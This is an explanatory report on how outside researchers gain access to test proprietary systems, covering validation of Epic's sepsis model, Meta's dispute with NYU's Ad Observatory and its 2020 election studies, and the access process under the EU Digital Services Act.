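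Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that the first version of the model did not keep even moderate performance when they compared it with clinicians' own recognition of sepsis. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 encounters in two county emergency departments, with alerts at the recommended threshold of 6. The median lead time was zero minutes, so at least half the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis itself. Within a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7% of cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct.

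### Why the hospital could run the test

The Michigan researchers needed no patient data from Epic because their university's hospital was a customer. The software had stored its scores in the hospital's records, which also held the laboratory results, drug orders and diagnoses that showed who had developed sepsis. The researchers therefore had a complete record of the model's use at the hospital and of the patients' outcomes. As a customer, the hospital also had access to Epic's documentation, which included a performance figure to compare with its own.

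Researchers at other institutions could repeat the work without sharing patient records. In the 2026 study, each of four health systems analyzed its own patients' records, and the team pooled only the results. Ethics boards at all four approved the study and waived individual consent because it used existing records and posed minimal risk to patients.

Researchers can take this route if their hospital has bought the product, and the results describe that hospital. The Michigan team could measure how the model performed on thousands of patients, but that alone would not tell them how much each input contributed. Singh argued that Epic's models deserve more scrutiny because Epic sells them while also controlling the software in which other companies' models must run, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).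 He also praised Epic for letting hospitals run their own models in its software.

### What a customer may say about the software

A hospital that has the data may still lack the right to publish the results. Contracts for health-record software could once restrict what customers said about the product, and university rules against sponsor vetoes do not cover such contracts.

Congress acted against such clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Act made free communication a condition of certification, the federal approval that record software needs if hospitals are to use it in Medicare's reporting programs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, put the condition into effect with a rule published in May 2020. Under eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, the current text of the rule, a developer may not prohibit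 or restrict communication about six subjects:

- the usability of its software
- its interoperability, or ability to exchange data with other systems
- its security
- relevant information about users' experiences with it
- the developer's business practices in exchanging health information
- the way in which a user has used it

The extent of the protection depends on the purpose and audience of the disclosure. A hospital that reports a hazard to a government agency, an accreditation body or a patient safety organization may disclose anything relevant to these subjects, including trade secrets. The same full protection covers disclosures required by law, reports to government agencies about cybersecurity threats or unlawful practices, and complaints to ONC or its certification bodies that a developer has broken the certification rules.

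A journal article is not on that list. The rule still protects it, but the developer may impose certain limits. It may forbid disclosure of "non-user-facing aspects" of the software and may protect its intellectual property, though no more broadly than necessary. It may require authors to use no more screenshots than they need and to leave them unaltered apart from notes and resizing. It may also restrict its own employees and contractors, and people who learned something only by testing a product before release. Once the product is on sale, the developer can no longer use the testing exception to impose a general ban on discussing it.

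The rule does not mention predictive models or accuracy, and ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) states that it applies only to certified software. It probably protects a study like Michigan's if the model comes as part of a certified record system, because staff see the scores and alerts, and how often those were right is relevant information about users' experience. The rule may not protect disclosure of the model's weights, since users do not see them and Epic could claim them as intellectual property. It is less clear whether the rule covers a developer's internal validation figures. Confidentiality alone is not a permitted ground for restricting disclosure, but a developer might argue that such documents describe non-user-facing aspects of the software. Protection is also doubtful for a model that a hospital buys separately from a company with no certified product.

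Developers may not enforce a clause that breaks the rule. If a contract contained one on June 30, 2020, the developer must remove it when the parties next renew or modify the contract, and until then must tell the customer every year that it won't enforce the clause. The protection applies to most of American medicine, because 99% of hospitals reported having a certified record system in 2024, according to survey data cited in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). But the rule protects only speech, and doesn't oblige a developer to hand over data, documents or a copy of the model.

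It is unclear whether the rule affected the Michigan paper, which appeared about a year after the rule was published. But the rule did weaken Epic's legal basis for objecting.

### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022, 17 months after the Michigan paper. It replaced the regression with a large set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A hospital can now train the model on its own past patients. Epic also changed the model's target from billing codes to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. These changes closely address the published criticisms, which suggests the criticisms influenced Epic, although it may have planned some of the changes anyway.

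Wong and colleagues tested the new version in 2026 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, which makes the results comparable across sites. OHSU is Oregon Health & Science University.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions (%) | 4.1 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
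| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis (%) | 13 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count (%) | 30.1 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 20.0 |
| Median lead over clinicians, in cases caught (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The old version, still running silently, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites, and the new one did better on every measure. The new version also passed the check that the old one had failed. Its AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician first showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

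Epic's 2021 reply looks more convincing given these results. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a threshold copied from another hospital could produce far too many alerts or far too few. Tuning may also have contributed to the improvement, but every site had tuned the model before use, so the study can't separate the effect of tuning from that of Epic's other changes.

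False alarms remain common even where the AUC is high, because sepsis is rare. Of every 10,000 encounters at MetroHealth, about 180 involve sepsis. The model catches 60% of these, or 108, but it also wrongly flags 4% of the other 9,820, producing 393 false alarms, or nearly four for every correct alert. The ratio is worse if an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours. Staff at the four systems would then have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts for each correct one.

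A model can also look good or poor depending on the unit of evaluation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint from Tufts, found that the new version had an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. The patient-level figure roughly measures how well the model picks out patients who will develop sepsis at some point in their stay. A nurse needs something closer to the prediction-level figure, which measures how well the score at a given moment predicts what will happen next.

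The 2026 study may overstate the model's performance for two reasons. First, it excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores from that period. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases. This is a limit on the tool, though it can hardly warn of sepsis that is already present when the patient arrives. Second, staff were responding to the alerts during the study. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders could help make the patient a recorded sepsis case, and the alert would then look correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four systems, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

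Michigan's hospital used the first version for alerts until it switched to the new version in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their results. Epic said that by August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version for live predictions, and more than 100 organizations were still using the old one. Epic's own accuracy figures for the new version, AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, appear in the 2026 paper with a Microsoft Teams meeting cited as their source.

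### The federal disclosure rule and its repeal

The hospitals that had relied on Epic's original figures would have benefited from knowing how Epic defined sepsis. ONC (2024) made disclosing this kind of information a condition of certification in its HTI-1 rule. From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied as part of certified software. These included who built and funded the tool, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also had to assess and manage the tool's risks. They had to give the information only to users of the software, so a researcher without a customer's access had no right to it.

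ONC repealed these duties in October 2026 with a rule called HTI-5, which takes effect on December 28, 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) lists the requirements on source attributes and risk management among those removed. It adds that developers may still have duties under customer contracts, nondiscrimination law and, for some tools, Food and Drug Administration rules. HTI-5 keeps the condition on communications. The contents list in the text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), shows changes to five other conditions that developers must meet but none to that one.

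ONC's reasoning relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. This is believable, since a nurse with a full ward has no time to read about training data. But the information was probably most useful to the people who decide whether to buy a tool and where to set its threshold. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements.

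Even with the source attributes, hospitals would have needed to test the model on local patients. Michigan had Epic's performance figures but learned only from its own study that they did not hold there. Disclosure could, however, have alerted a hospital to the model's use of billing codes before it switched the model on. Once the repeal takes effect, hospitals that want such details will often have to negotiate for them, and Legal 500 advises hospitals to review their license and service agreements. They can instead test the tool on their own records, but hospitals commonly install sepsis prediction tools without doing so, according to Wong and colleagues.

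## Two studies of Facebook in 2020, one shut out and one invited

The Michigan researchers could test the sepsis model because their own hospital held the records of its use. Only Facebook holds complete records of what people see on its service, but each user's screen shows a small part of that information. Two academic projects used these two sources to study Facebook around the US presidential election of November 2020. New York University's (NYU) Ad Observatory collected political ads from volunteers' browsers without the company's agreement. Separately, 17 academics worked with the company's own researchers on experiments that changed what consenting users saw. The company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, closed the NYU team's accounts and promoted the findings of the joint experiments.

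### Ads from volunteers' browsers

Facebook already ran a public archive of political ads, the Ad Library, which named each ad's sponsor and gave rough ranges for its cost and number of views. It gave less detail on how the advertiser had chosen the audience. The Ad Observatory studied this targeting through data donation, in which users give researchers their own records of a service. Volunteers installed a browser extension called Ad Observer. When they opened Facebook, the extension copied the ads on the page and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one, then sent the copies to NYU.

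The project grew out of work that began in 2017 at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, according to The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021). The extension was free and open source, so anyone could inspect what it collected. Journalists and academics could use the Ad Observatory from September 15, 2020, seven weeks before the election.

People who install such an extension probably differ from the average user, and a browser extension can't record ads shown in a phone app. The Ad Observatory therefore couldn't determine what share of all Facebook users had seen an ad. But one volunteer's copy was enough to show that the ad had run and whether Facebook had labeled it as political.

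Facebook offered researchers its own data on ad targeting but left out ads with fewer than 100 views, saying the exclusion protected users' privacy. Laura Edelson, one of the Ad Observatory's leaders, told Digiday that the omission was serious. A campaign can aim a false claim at a very small group in one place, and such an ad may never reach 100 views.

### The account closures

In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the NYU team stop using the extension, but the team kept it running. On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the personal accounts of Edelson, her colleague Damon McCoy and others on the project. It also cut off their access to its APIs and disabled the project's other apps and pages, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021).

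Facebook had much more power over the team's other research than over the extension it objected to. The closures did not stop the extension, which ran in the volunteers' browsers, and the researchers said it was still sending them data (Fortune, 2021). But they lost access to Ad Library data and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool for following public posts. Edelson and McCoy (2021), in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next*, wrote that they had to suspend investigations into Facebook's role in spreading vaccine misinformation and in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

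Facebook justified the closures on privacy grounds. Mike Clark, a product director, wrote that the team had programmed the extension to evade Facebook's detection systems and that it collected usernames and links to user profiles, according to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*. A volunteer can consent to share their own data but not the name of a friend who appears on the same page. Facebook had reason to be cautious about such data because in 2019 it had agreed to a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a university researcher's quiz app had harvested information about millions of people who never installed it.

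Mozilla's judgment on whether the extension endangered anyone's privacy deserves more weight than that of either party to the dispute. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had audited the project for privacy, and its chief security officer wrote that Facebook's claims "simply do not hold water", as quoted in The Verge's *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’* (2021).

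Clark also wrote that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The settlement did not require the closures, though many readers would conclude from this wording that it did. Facebook later told Wired that the researchers had violated privacy terms it had created in response to the order, not the order itself, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*. On August 5, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, published a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that said it was inaccurate to suggest that the settlement required the closures. He wrote that the settlement left Facebook free to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

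Levine's letter corrected the public record but gave the team nothing it could enforce. He noted that the FTC does not resolve individual disputes between Facebook and third parties. Facebook could still rely on its terms of service, whose legal force depends on contract and computer-crime law. Verdict reported that Alex Abdo of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the researchers, asked Facebook to add an exception to those terms for research that protects privacy.

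### An audit of the political-ad detector

Facebook requires advertisers to declare ads about elections, politics or social issues, and relies mainly on automated review to find undeclared ones. *An Audit of Facebook’s Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022), another study to which Edelson and McCoy contributed, measured how well this review worked.

For the audit, the team, from NYU and KU Leuven in Belgium, collected ads from the Ad Library's website rather than from the volunteers. The website showed every ad a page was currently running, political or not. The Ad Library's API could not reveal political ads that Facebook had missed, because it returned only those Facebook already knew to be political. Missed ads also disappeared from the website when they stopped running, so the team had to copy them while they were live. It visited each page about once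 a day from July 9, 2020 to February 9, 2021, and checked each ad again 14 days after first seeing it to find out whether Facebook had caught it. Facebook's terms may have prohibited this automated collection, but the researchers judged that the public interest justified it.

They gathered 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages, including 4.2 million that the advertiser had declared or Facebook had detected as political. Facebook had detected 72,678 undeclared ads within the 14 days. Three of the researchers checked a random sample of 300 of these ads from the United States against Facebook's definition of a political ad. They classified 55% as not political and 22% as political, and could not agree on the other 23%. The false detections included a Las Vegas car dealer's ad for new models, which appears in Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook*. The paper puts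 the detector's precision, the share of detections that were correct, at 45%, but this counts every disputed ad as a correct detection. If every disputed ad was a false detection, precision was 22%.

Missed ads are harder to count because somebody has to decide which ads are political. The team avoided most of this problem by looking only at candidates, parties and other clearly political pages, which must declare all their ads.

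| Ads from clearly political pages | Worldwide | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Not declared by the advertiser | 122,973 | 11,356 |
| Caught by Facebook within 14 days | 6,010 (4.9%) | 416 (3.7%) |
| Missed by Facebook | 116,963 | 10,940 |
| Missed, as a share of all these pages' ads | 4.5% | 0.96% |

Le Pochat and colleagues conclude from figures like those in the last row that Facebook enforced its policy much better in the United States than elsewhere. In Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia, Facebook missed between 30% and 45% of the ads from such pages. But Facebook caught no larger a share of undeclared ads in the United States than worldwide (second row). The American miss rate was low because American political advertisers declared nearly all their ads.

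Facebook's enforcement may still explain why they did. Facebook initially reviews each ad before it runs, and it said that it had rejected 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States before the election because the advertiser had not completed its authorization process. The audit could not see ads that failed this review. It measured only how well Facebook caught those that got through, and the detector clearly did that badly.

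The failures also weakened Facebook's temporary ban on political ads in the United States after the election. During the ban, over a thousand pages that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 ads without declaring them as political. Le Pochat and colleagues consider these ads very likely to have been political too, so advertisers who obeyed the ban were at a disadvantage.

Facebook closed the accounts six months after the team had finished collecting ads, too late to prevent the study. The researchers had talked to Facebook about the general problems in connection with earlier work, but they didn't need its approval to publish.

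### The terms of the joint study

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of NYU led the outside academics in the joint study and chose the other 15. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company, so that nobody could say it had bought their conclusions. Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that neither the company nor its researchers could restrict the findings.

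The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings, read drafts and emails, and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded in "Independence by Permission", published in *Science* in 2023, that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was not a model for future collaborations between companies and universities.

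Wagner explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta and the academics designed the studies together, and the academics made the final decisions on research design. But Meta could refuse a proposal on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics invent new features to test. They could study what happened when users left Facebook or got a simpler feed, but could not try out a feed designed to reduce polarization.

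Only Meta's staff handled the raw data on individual users. The academics checked the code and watched on a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran analyses. The academics also decided how to interpret the results and frame the papers. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the first four papers until a few weeks before publication. These terms compare well with university rules against sponsor vetoes when it comes to control of the text, but Meta kept some control over the research questions.

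Both sides preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, so dropping an unwelcome result or switching to a more flattering measure would leave evidence. But preregistration does not oblige a company to reveal everything its staff know. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One team of academics asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

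He was also uneasy about the order of the papers. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the on-platform experiments first, and told him that these were probably the least likely to show large effects. The order had an innocent reason, since experiments were quicker to analyze and leading journals like their causal evidence, and the academics agreed to it. But the first headlines were mostly good for Meta, and they appeared when at least 13 papers were still unfinished.

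### The chronological-feed experiment

The best known of these experiments tested whether Facebook's ranking algorithm makes people more politically hostile. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to either the usual algorithmic feed or one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. The team invited participants through messages at the top of their feeds, asked them to complete five surveys and, with their permission, tracked their activity on the platforms.

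The team expected the chronological feed to reduce polarization, including affective polarization (dislike of the other party and its supporters). The team also expected people to learn less about the campaign and participate less in politics.

The chronological feed did change what people did and saw, as Iyer (2023) summarizes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Participants who had it spent much less time on both platforms, and liked, commented and reshared less. Some of their time went to competitors, with use of TikTok up 36% and YouTube up 20%. On Facebook, the share of content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

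The two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, issue polarization, knowledge of the election or political participation. Two parallel experiments on Facebook, one that removed reshared posts and one that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third, also found no significant effect on polarization.

These results are good evidence that changing one person's feed for a few weeks before an American election does little to that person's political attitudes. They are weaker evidence about Facebook's effect on the country. The participants' friends still had the algorithmic feed, which influenced what those friends saw and shared. The main measure of polarization came about halfway through the three months, as Cunningham (2023) points out, which left less time for attitudes to change. Participants were also unusual. In the reshares experiment, only 1.3% of people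 who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user. The team weighted its results to correct for such differences, but weighting can correct only for the characteristics it includes.

The academics controlled the text of their papers but not what Meta said about them. Clegg wrote that the studies added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed that social media was the only cause. *Science* also objected to Clegg's reading, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected.

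### The emergency changes

In September 2024, *Science* published a more damaging criticism of the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary changes to the news feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The changes altered the experiment's control condition, the algorithmic feed, while the experiment was running, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

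Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta data set on views of links shared on Facebook. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021. They argued that this could explain a considerable part of the experiment's finding that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

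A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes account for between a fifth and a half of the reported gap, and that the ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 59, a gap of 41%. If the emergency changes lowered that number by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 items (59 ÷ 0.76), a gap of 22%. If they lowered it only on the 51 of the experiment's 91 days that fell on or after November 3, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 68 items, a gap of 32%.

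The calculation assumes that the emergency changes affected only the algorithmic feed. It also treats the two studies' measures as equivalent, although they defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from any source with two or more reports against it. Election misinformation may also have been more common than usual in those months, in which case the 24% drop understates the effect of the changes.

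The implications for polarization are less clear. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta was trying to make calmer, so it can't rule out that the ordinary algorithm polarizes people. But if the main survey on polarization came halfway through the experiment, Meta's changes had little time to influence the answers.

Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that the academics stood by their process and results, and noted that they had presented their findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had warned that the results might differ under another ranking system. That is a reasonable caution about applying the results elsewhere, but a reader could not have learned from it that the ranking system had changed during the experiment. *Science* itself published an editorial saying that the emergency changes may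 have affected the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Nobody outside Meta can settle the question, because the exact timing and effects of most of the changes are not public. Jackson had helped write a memo, later leaked, for the congressional committee that investigated the Capitol attack. It describes 12 of the 63 changes. One of them demoted posts whose keywords matched claims of voter fraud, and Meta withdrew it on November 30. Others demoted publishers with low quality ratings. Meta lifted several in early December, before the experiment ended, and restored them after January 6.

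There is no sign that Meta made the changes to influence the study. The press had reported its plans for such measures in October 2020, and Meta had an obvious reason to adopt them. Bagchi and colleagues worry that a company could alter its algorithm to look better if it knew it was being studied, and that outsiders couldn't tell. Platforms don't register major changes to their algorithms the way researchers preregister their experiments.

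Bagchi and colleagues could make their criticism because Meta had already given outside researchers the data on links. The team had signed a data-sharing agreement, but Meta neither oversaw nor reviewed their study. When they published, Meta had not updated the data set since 2022.

### What happened to Facebook and its research tools

In 2022, Meta began adding summary information on ad targeting to the public Ad Library, which partly filled the gap the Ad Observatory had worked on. The Ad Observatory had shown demand for such data, but politicians and journalists had asked for it too. It is unclear whether the audit led Meta to repair its detector.

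The feed experiments probably had little influence on the feed. Wagner thought the papers had taken too long to bring about major changes before the 2024 election. Meta changed the feed a great deal in these years, but for its own reasons. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examined posts from 40 news organizations and found that users' reactions to them fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to non-news pages rose. In 2025 Meta ended the policy that had made news less visible, and reactions to news increased again. When the experiments were published in July 2023, more than two and a half years after they had ended, their results described a feed that Facebook no longer used.

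Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such studies. He concludes that regulators should instead require companies to measure and disclose their own effects. That would relieve universities of a task they can't keep up with, though outsiders would still need a way to check the disclosures.

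An archive at the University of Michigan released data from the partnership's study for others to use on the day the first papers appeared, according to ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* (2023). More papers followed, including one by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025). But Meta did not set up a comparable partnership for the 2024 election.

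Meta also closed CrowdTangle on August 14, 2024, less than three months before that election. Journalists and researchers had used it to see which public posts were spreading. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers public posts, pages, groups and events on Facebook, and Clegg had presented its test version alongside the 2023 papers. Researchers must apply for access, and Meta limited eligibility to academic and nonprofit institutions, which excluded most newsrooms.

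Researchers had used browser extensions to collect ads, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) developed one that reordered people's feeds as they browsed, without the platform's cooperation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports a ten-day test on 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and showing these more or less prominently changed how participants felt about the other party. Meta had refused to let the academics try this kind of new intervention in 2020. The X experiment was much smaller and shorter than Meta's, and on a different platform, so it does not contradict the earlier results.

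## The EU's legal right to platform data

Meta decided which data the academics in its 2020 election studies could analyze. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now obliges very large online platforms and search engines to give qualified researchers data for studying "systemic risks" in the EU. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors, and users' physical and mental well-being.

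These rules apply to a service once it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the European Commission has designated it. The Commission had designated 28 services by the end of August 2026, according to Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*. The designated services include some from Meta, Google, X and TikTok.

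### Two routes, with different gatekeepers

Article 40 treats public and non-public data separately. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research center, gives personalized recommendation histories and internal documentation as examples of non-public data.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who may apply | Researchers, including those at nonprofit groups | Researchers affiliated with a research organization |
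| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform is established |
| What the data might be | Public posts and their counts of likes and shares | Recommendation histories, moderation records, internal documents |
| Commitment to publish | Not a condition | A condition |

The second route is for vetted researchers. Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, usually decides who qualifies, because most of the big platforms have their EU base in Ireland. Its page *Vetted Researcher Data Access* summarizes seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must show that they can keep the data secure and confidential, and that the data and time frame they request are necessary and proportionate. The study must contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU or assessing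 the measures against them. Applicants must also commit to making their results available free of charge within a reasonable period after finishing.

Approval covers only the data and the project in the application. A professor approved as a vetted researcher for one study must apply again for the next, and a study comparing three platforms requires three applications.

The publication condition requires researchers to promise to publish before they can get the data, whereas academics given access by a company have usually had to negotiate for the right to publish. None of the seven conditions lets the platform review the paper. The company may still gain some influence through the data access contract it negotiates with the researchers after approval. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, advise universities to study platforms' nondisclosure agreements to prepare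 for these negotiations.

### One request, step by step

The procedure comes partly from Article 40 and partly from a delegated act, a more detailed regulation that the Commission adopted on July 1, 2025. The act took effect on October 29, 2025, according to the Bulgarian regulator's notice, *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*.

Suppose a team at a Dutch university suspects that a video platform based in Ireland wrongly removes more posts in Romanian than in English. A classifier, software that scores each post for hate speech, makes most of these removals. The team could not test its suspicion with public data alone, because removed posts are no longer public and the classifier's scores were never published.

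The team then has to specify the data it wants without knowing exactly what the platform keeps. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial in a September 2026 keynote, according to notes by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. The team would probably ask for samples of removed posts and of posts left online, with each post's language and date, the classifier's score and version, and the outcome of any appeal.

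It also has to justify the size of the samples, because the request must be proportionate. Say the team expects about 10% of removals to be mistakes and wants to estimate that share within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. For each language it needs about

1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 865 removed posts.

For five languages, the total is roughly 4,300 posts, and requesting that many is much easier to defend than requesting every removal in a year. The team would still need people to judge each post, and those people may disagree, as the researchers who checked Facebook's political-ad detector often did.

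Hate speech that the classifier missed is harder to sample. If one in 1,000 posts left online breaks the rule, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one such post. The team could find far more by sampling the online posts that the classifier scored highest. If half the missed posts are among the top-scoring 1%, then 5% of the posts in that group break the rule, and a sample of 1,000 from it would contain about 50. The team would need a separate sample of the lower-scoring posts to estimate the rest. It therefore has a strong reason to request the scores, although the platform is likely to consider them the most sensitive part of the request.

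The posts contain personal data, so the application must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The university would normally carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people in the data and how to guard against those risks. The team then files everything through an online portal, either with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, or with the Dutch regulator. Coimisiún na Meán encourages EU researchers to apply through their own country's regulator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the file. In either case, Coimisiún na Meán makes the decision, which is due within about 80 working days.

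If the Irish regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a reasoned request, a formal demand that specifies the data, the means of access and a deadline. Under Article 40(5), the platform has 15 days to ask for an amendment on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. A trade secret is therefore not an automatic reason to refuse, and a platform that asks for an amendment must propose another way to serve the purpose of the request.

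In this case, the platform might reply that it deletes removed posts after six months and offer more recent ones. It might also argue that exact scores would help people write hateful posts that the classifier would miss, and offer scores grouped into ten bands instead. The bands would be good enough for sampling but might not show the platform's exact threshold for removal. The regulator has 15 days to decide on the amendment.

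After that, the platform can seek mediation. But a platform that believes the researchers are entitled to no data at all may have to challenge the reasoned request in court when it arrives, because the time limits for appeals are tight, according to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, the law firm Matheson's guide to the Irish process.

Finally, the team gets access in the form the request specifies. For sensitive posts, this could be a secure processing environment, where researchers can analyze the data but can't take the raw records away. Coimisiún na Meán continues to monitor the project and can end access if the team no longer meets the conditions.

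If each step took as long as the law allows, the assessment and one amendment request would take about 20 weeks, not counting mediation or the platform's time to deliver the data. The platform could replace its classifier in that time, but this would matter less to the team than to someone testing a live product, because the team has asked for past records. Once it had the data, the team could publish the error rates for each language but probably not the posts, so anyone who wanted to check its judgments would need their own approval to access the posts.

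### The record since October 2025

National regulators had received 49 applications for vetted access by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data, and the topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. According to Bruns's September 16 record of Weller's keynote, she said that regulators had not approved any application for non-public data. If that is right, nobody could have published a study based on vetted access by then, nearly eleven months after the route opened.

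Goanta and Iamnitchi's post describes one refusal in detail. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks, so the topic was well within the law's purpose. The team asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not return reliably, and for non-public material such as reported content, data on reshares outside the platform and internal enforcement guidelines.

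The Irish regulator rejected the request on February 19, 2026, 114 days later. It found that the application failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved its status or shown enough independence from commercial interests. Its security measures, its case for needing the data and time frames it requested, and its account of what it would publish were also insufficient.

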